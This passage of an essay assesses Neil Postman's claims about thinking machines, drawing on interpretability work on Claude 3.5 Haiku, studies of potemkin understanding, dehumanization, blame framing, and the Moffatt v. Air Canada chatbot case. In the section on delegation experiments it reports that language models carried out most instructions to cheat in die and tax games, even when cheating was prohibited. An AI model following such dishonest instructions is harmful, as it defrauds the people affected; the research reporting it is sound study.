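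Seth also treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions, so a machine that proves theorems doesn't count against his view. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, also separates the two. He uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is only the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, that where they do they need only the access kind, and that current models can have that kind. He doesn't claim that the models feel anything. He and Seth could both be right, and if so, Postman was wrong to treat understanding and feeling as inseparable.

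### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can now test some of this by looking inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic, their employer, released in October 2024. A single unit in such a network is hard to interpret because it serves many unrelated functions, so they built a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas. They label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, and then trace which features strengthen which others.

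Researchers gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it supplied "Austin". A trace of its computation showed that it got there partly by way of Texas, not just by recalling a similar sentence it had memorized. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The model also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

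A trace through a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the real one, so the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

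The swap is the best evidence here, because the word "Texas" never appears in the prompt. Something inside the network plays the role that the idea of Texas would play in a person's reasoning, and replacing it with California changes the answer to match. In ELIZA, by contrast, replacing "hate" with a nonsense word changed only that word in the reply. The language model's mechanisms also don't seem closely tied to English. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found that features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line.

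The researchers acknowledge that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, that the published cases are successes, and that even those capture a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. Their work shows that a language model can reason through an intermediate idea, but it can't establish how often this happens.

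### Right definitions, wrong examples

The best-known evidence on the other side concerns mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by arguing that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions will expose the error.

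They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct one. A set of questions is a "keystone" if any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. This guarantee covers only the ways in which humans go wrong, so a machine that goes wrong in other ways could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong *f*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. King Thamus had the same worry about pupils who learned from writing.

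To measure it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. When they judged whether a given example fit the concept, a little over a quarter of their answers were wrong (reported as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing would score 1). In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

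*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no competent person would make, but these are a poor substitute for a measured human error rate. The post also argues that the scaling inflates the results, and halves all three failure rates to correct for it. That goes too far, because the paper doubled only the figure for judging examples. The failure rates of 40 per cent on the other tasks need no such correction, and the post itself accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

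The study's age is a bigger problem for anyone applying it to the systems of late 2026, because its seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Even then, the results were starting to differ for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a separate test, the researchers had each model produce an example of a concept and later asked the same model whether it was one. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance and lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for contradicting itself and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, 0.66 against 0.46, when each had to grade its own answers to new questions about a concept, so being consistent about one's own examples is evidently only part of understanding.

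*The Grounding Gap* (May 2026) comes closer to what Postman meant by meaning. It repeats, with 21 language models, experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people did, and relied more on other abstractions. Their lists were similar to one another but matched the human lists very poorly, and larger models came no closer. The models did reasonably well when asked to rate concepts instead of describing them, and two of them had internal features for the relevant categories. So the models seem to have at least some of the information, but it doesn't shape the properties they come up with on their own.

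### What is left of "cannot understand"

Postman described ELIZA as a program that turns the user's statements around, and reasoned from it to computers in general. The Dallas experiment shows that language models do more than rearrange the user's words. They also seem to do more than rearrange their training text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) acknowledges that they reproduce some of it word for word, but Knuth's problem was open, so there was no known solution to copy. Postman's defenders could reasonably argue that the models only rearrange training text if someone found both that solution and the argument behind Claude's improved bound already in print, and showed that the models had drawn on them.

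Postman was also wrong that machines cannot understand, if understanding is an ability. Solving an open mathematical problem is a very convincing case of using information correctly in a new situation. The ability is uneven, and the potemkin results are a good reason not to infer it from a fluent definition. It has to be judged subject by subject, as it does with people. There would be strong evidence against the machines if the potemkin study were repeated with current models and a human comparison group, and the models still failed to use concepts they had defined while people who gave equally good definitions succeeded. If the models failed in this way even in the mathematics where they do original work, it would be reasonable to ask whether "understanding" is the right word for whatever produces the results.

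Nobody yet knows whether machines can feel. Most of the evidence people cite is worthless, because a model trained on billions of human sentences about pain will produce convincing sentences about pain whether or not it feels any. Evidence from inside the models is better but doesn't yet show whether they feel anything. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of primitive circuits that track the extent of the model's knowledge, but a system could do that without feeling. Postman may well be right about today's models, and Seth has supplied the argument that Postman's view lacked. The answer will depend on research into humans and other animals. If their experience turned out to depend on metabolism or the regulation of a body, Postman would look right about any machine without these. If it depended instead on some pattern of information processing, researchers could look for the same pattern in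 a network.

Postman's safest claim is that a computer cannot have a *human* mental life. No language model has had a childhood or expects to die, and *The Grounding Gap* suggests that the difference shows even in how the models describe ideas. Hinton talks of them as beings like us, but he also calls them "alien beings" and points out that they can outlast their hardware and pool what their copies have learned. Postman's claim is close to what Weizenbaum believed in 1976, and it could be true even if the models understand a great deal. To overturn it, someone would have to build a machine with a body, an upbringing and needs much like ours, and McCarthy doubted that anyone would want to.

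## What talk of thinking machines does to people

Postman's second argument could be right even if he was wrong about what machines can do. Even if a language model understood Chinese perfectly, it could still be bad for people to think of themselves as computers, or for a bank to blame its computer for a mistake. Postman argues that talk of thinking machines does both kinds of harm (pp. 111–118). People who picture themselves as information processors lose confidence in human judgment, and officials stop answering for decisions that the computer seems to have made.

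### People as information processors

Postman took the picture of humans as information processors from *Turing's Man* (1984) by J. David Bolter, a classicist who had also trained in computer science. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the same year, Bolter described it as the idea that human beings are "nature's digital computers". He noted that psychologists already spoke of visual "input" and of "storing and retrieving" memories. He thought the comparison tempted programmers because a computer, unlike a typewriter, can work unattended for hours and can even surprise its programmer.

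Bolter recognized that such comparisons were old. Descartes and Leibniz had compared bodies to clockwork, and eighteenth-century craftsmen built a mechanical duck that quacked and ate. Bolter objected that researchers in artificial intelligence accept an explanation of the mind only if a computer can run it, and so decide in advance that the mind is a kind of computation. A physicist, by contrast, may find that a theory won't fit on a computer.

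Postman was more worried about how people would come to value themselves. He says that a technopoly needs people to believe they are at their best when they behave like machines, and that we have given up the human ability to see things whole and put our faith in calculation instead. His evidence is mostly a few phrases, such as "hard wiring" and "programming" oneself. But someone who says she is hard-wired to like sugar may think no worse of her own judgment. A year later, Biron (1993) made much the same argument in *The computational metaphor and computer criticism*, blaming the troubled relationship between people and computers on confusion about "what is human and what is machine", though he conceded that the computational metaphor had formidable scientific support.

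Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, supply some of the missing evidence. They reasoned that people who credit a machine with a human-like mind will see machines and humans as more alike. Since people still rate the machine lower, their rating of humans should fall. In one experiment, 280 people recruited online read an article about AI that ended by claiming either that AI systems with emotional intelligence can "feel" emotions or that algorithms generate these systems' responses without real feeling. The readers then rated a random stranger from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed, mature human). The ratings averaged 78 among those who had read that AI can feel and 83 among the rest.

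Kim and McGill then had the same people read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and choose either an Amazon or a Costco gift card to receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about machines that feel, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others. In another experiment, 331 people read about a customer-service program and could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human service staff. Half donated it when the program summarized customers' details, but 37 per cent did when it adapted to customers' emotions.

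Postman thought computers encouraged mechanical views of people so strongly because they "think" rather than work. Kim and McGill's results suggest that a machine's ability to respond to emotions has this effect, rather than its ability to think. Among 651 people, those who read about a virtual therapist that responds to emotions then rated other people as less human, whereas those who read about a highly capable diagnostic program did not. McCarthy had advised against giving machines emotions in 1983, but for a different reason. He thought people already had enough trouble working out their duties to one another and to animals without adding robots that they would feel sorry for.

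The effect can also reverse. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. The dancing robot led viewers to rate other people as less human, but viewers who had also read that it could see infrared and X-rays rated people as more human. Emphasizing how machines differ from us may therefore keep us from seeing each other as less human.

All these effects are small, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. They asked about strangers and service workers, so their experiments can't show whether people trust their own judgment less. But the results support Postman's suspicion that treating machines as more human can make people seem less human.

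### "The computer shows"

Postman's "most chilling" example is the computer worm of 1988. He dates the outbreak to November 4, but Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the program on the evening of November 2. Postman's date is probably that of the early newspaper reports. He also says the worm was "explicitly designed to disable computers", but it carried no instructions to destroy anything. It clogged machines because it copied itself too often.

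Postman relied for the press coverage on Raymond Gozzi, who had collected the newspapers' medical vocabulary for *Et Cetera*, Postman's old journal. Postman reasoned that a computer that can be ill can also be healthy, and that a healthy one can think clearly, make decisions and so have a will of its own. This inference fails at an early step, because wheat and oysters also fall ill and nobody expects them to make decisions. Talk of infection did not protect the person responsible either, since a federal jury convicted Morris in January 1990, two years before *Technopoly* came out.

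Postman's argument about grammar is stronger. He writes that "We use the computer to calculate" turns into "The computer calculates". The shorter sentence leaves out "we", the people using the computer, and that matters whether or not anyone believes that computers have a will. Postman also thinks it follows that the computer may decide not to calculate, but this is no more convincing than saying that a kettle that boils water may refuse to.

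He calls the result an "agentic shift", a term he borrows from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the 1960s Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks if an experimenter told them to. Milgram's subjects passed responsibility to the person in charge, and Postman extends the term to people who pass it to a machine. His example is the bank teller who can't tell you your balance because "the computers are down", which implies that nobody at the bank is responsible. The teller is telling the truth and is probably not at fault, but the bank, which the phrase doesn't mention, chose the computers and decided what would happen when they failed.

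As head of a university department, Postman noticed how obediently people accepted any explanation that began "The computer shows", and he admits that he occasionally used this excuse himself "when pressed to the wall". Nobody ever answered "Garbage in, garbage out". People don't ask who put the data in, or for whose convenience. Postman compares "The computer shows" to "It is God's will", and the people who hear it to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of.

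This is the most persuasive part of his argument, and it hardly depends on the metaphor of the machine as a person. Postman attributes the computer's authority to its "seeming intelligence and impartiality". A computer seems impartial because people think that, unlike an official, it has no friends, grudges or career to protect.

Postman's last example goes too far. Adolf Eichmann organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and Postman says he might never have had to answer for it if he could have said that computers directed the victims. But at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Eichmann pleaded that he had only carried out orders, and the court sentenced him to death. With that plea he was at least blaming other people who could be guilty. If he had blamed computers, the prosecutor would have asked who installed them and who gave them the names.

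### McCarthy's defence of mental words

McCarthy had answered the complaint about vocabulary nine years earlier, in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*. He agreed that describing machines in human terms is often a mistake, but wrote that it is a good idea when it "says something that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". If a customer says that a cash machine won't pay out because it "knows" there is no money in the account, they have understood the problem and can fix it by making a deposit. Someone who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and hits it has learned nothing, and McCarthy thought this "just as silly as ever".

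McCarthy also quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold. He thought the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. He compared such language to saying that a dog wants to go out, which doesn't commit the speaker to a theory about the dog's mind or to the view that the dog knows it is a dog.

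This is a good reply to Postman's claim that such words imply a will. But McCarthy's rule concerns whether the words help someone predict and use the machine, and they can do that while hiding who is responsible. In one of his own examples, a customer says that a store's billing computer wants its money and "intends to frighten me" with threatening letters. This description predicts well, because more letters will come, but it leaves out whoever at the store decided to threaten customers who pay late.

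McCarthy and Postman agreed that people are responsible for what computers do. At the end of the article, McCarthy predicted that computers would acquire whatever psychology suited their designers, "and they'll be fascist bastards if those designers don't think twice". He wanted programmers to think of a program as a servant that its user can control. He and Postman disagreed about whether describing machines in mental terms makes people's responsibility harder to see, a question that experiments can help to answer.

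### Does the wording move the blame?

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate, and described it as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the case to study how people divide responsibility.

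In their main experiment, roughly 320 people recruited online read about the making of such a picture. Some read that a human artist had used the software as a tool, and others read that the software was itself an artist. Those who read about a software artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less. They also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. The same pattern appeared when participants divided an award or a fine of $400,000 among the humans.

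Epstein and colleagues found that blame moved from one person to another when AI was described in human-like terms, rather than shrinking for everyone involved, as some critics had feared. This is only partly reassuring, because the person who escaped some of the blame was the machine's user, and Postman worried about the users of machines. The software artist also acted more independently in the human-like version of the story, so either its behavior or the wording could have caused the result.

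Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to testing the effect of grammar alone. They built on an experiment in which readers blamed a woman more, and thought she should pay more, if "she toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated that result. Petersen and Almor gave students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students rated the responsibility of the chatbot, its maker and the patients on a scale from 1 to 100.

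The 122 students in the final sample gave nearly the same average responsibility ratings for both wordings. The chatbot's rating was 50 when it was the subject of the sentence and 49 when it was not. The company's ratings were 72 and 69, a slight difference in the opposite direction from what Postman's argument predicts. The predicted effects appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI. In that model, making the chatbot the actor lowered the company's rating, and it raised the chatbot's rating among students with little experience. Petersen and Almor conclude that such language lets companies escape blame, but one small sample with nearly identical averages is weak evidence for that. The two wordings may also have been too similar, since neither says that the company made an error.

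Using an AI doesn't automatically excuse the user, either. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed a person more for harmful content produced with a language model than without one.

### Cheating by dial

Postman also thought that handing decisions to a computer changes people, so that they can pursue bad ends "without excessive remorse". Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.

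Other participants had to leave the reporting to a simple program. When they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they chose a set of example reports to train it on, about half chose honest ones. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose the most accurate setting. Only that setting counted as honest, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because anyone drawn to the middle of the dial counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were very similar among the half who did.

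These experiments varied how people delegate and didn't test human-like language, so they fit Postman's theory poorly. People cheated most when they used a dial with seven settings, which nobody is likely to mistake for a person. They seem to have cheated more because the dial let them benefit from a lie without spelling it out. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In a similar game about tax, people told machines to declare 83 per cent of their income, on average, and told humans to declare 85 per cent.

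Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now superseded, carried out about 60 per cent of these instructions in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. Explicitly prohibiting cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it. Postman worried about officials who use computers to avoid responsibility, but a bureaucracy that replaces its clerks with machines may also lose people who would have refused dishonest instructions.

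Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation in a game about a danger shared by a whole group.

### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is almost a real-life version of Postman's bank example. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. Its reply suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. He booked, and employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this.

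Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In a message to a mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) quotes the tribunal's reply that the airline was suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just part of the website, and the company was responsible for it. According to the lawyer Kirsten Thompson's summary, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024), the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

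The words "separate legal entity" are the tribunal's description of the airline's position. According to the tribunal, Air Canada denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", a phrase broad enough to include a human at a ticket desk. The case is good evidence that an institution will try to deny responsibility for its machine, but weaker evidence that describing machines in human terms led it to do so. The tribunal dismissed the excuse in a few sentences, which counts against Postman's fear that such excuses work. But Moffatt had to bring a legal claim over a few hundred dollars, and many customers would have given up when the employees said no.

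### The argument over wording now

Companies now describe their products in the way Postman disliked. Petersen and Almor quote Google's announcement that its model Gemini "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code", and OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". They think such language is dangerous because it may keep even experienced users from holding the companies accountable. They acknowledge that other researchers recommend human-like features because these make users trust AI more, but users' trust doesn't make a description accurate, even if it helps sell the product.

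Some people have better reasons for using mental words. Masley thinks "understand" is literally true of current systems. The Anthropic researchers who studied Claude's couplets reported that it plans its rhymes. The word "plans" passes McCarthy's test because it briefly describes something that people can check and that would take much longer to describe in terms of features and activations.

Both sides can be right, because a true description of a machine may still leave out the people responsible for it. "The model misread the scan" may be accurate, but "The hospital relied on a model that misread the scan" keeps the mental verb and also names someone who can answer for the error. Petersen and Almor could test whether this matters by adding a third version of their story, in which the company releases a chatbot that makes the error. If readers blamed the company as much as they did when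 the chatbot was only an instrument, writers could keep the verbs Postman objected to, as long as they also named the people responsible.
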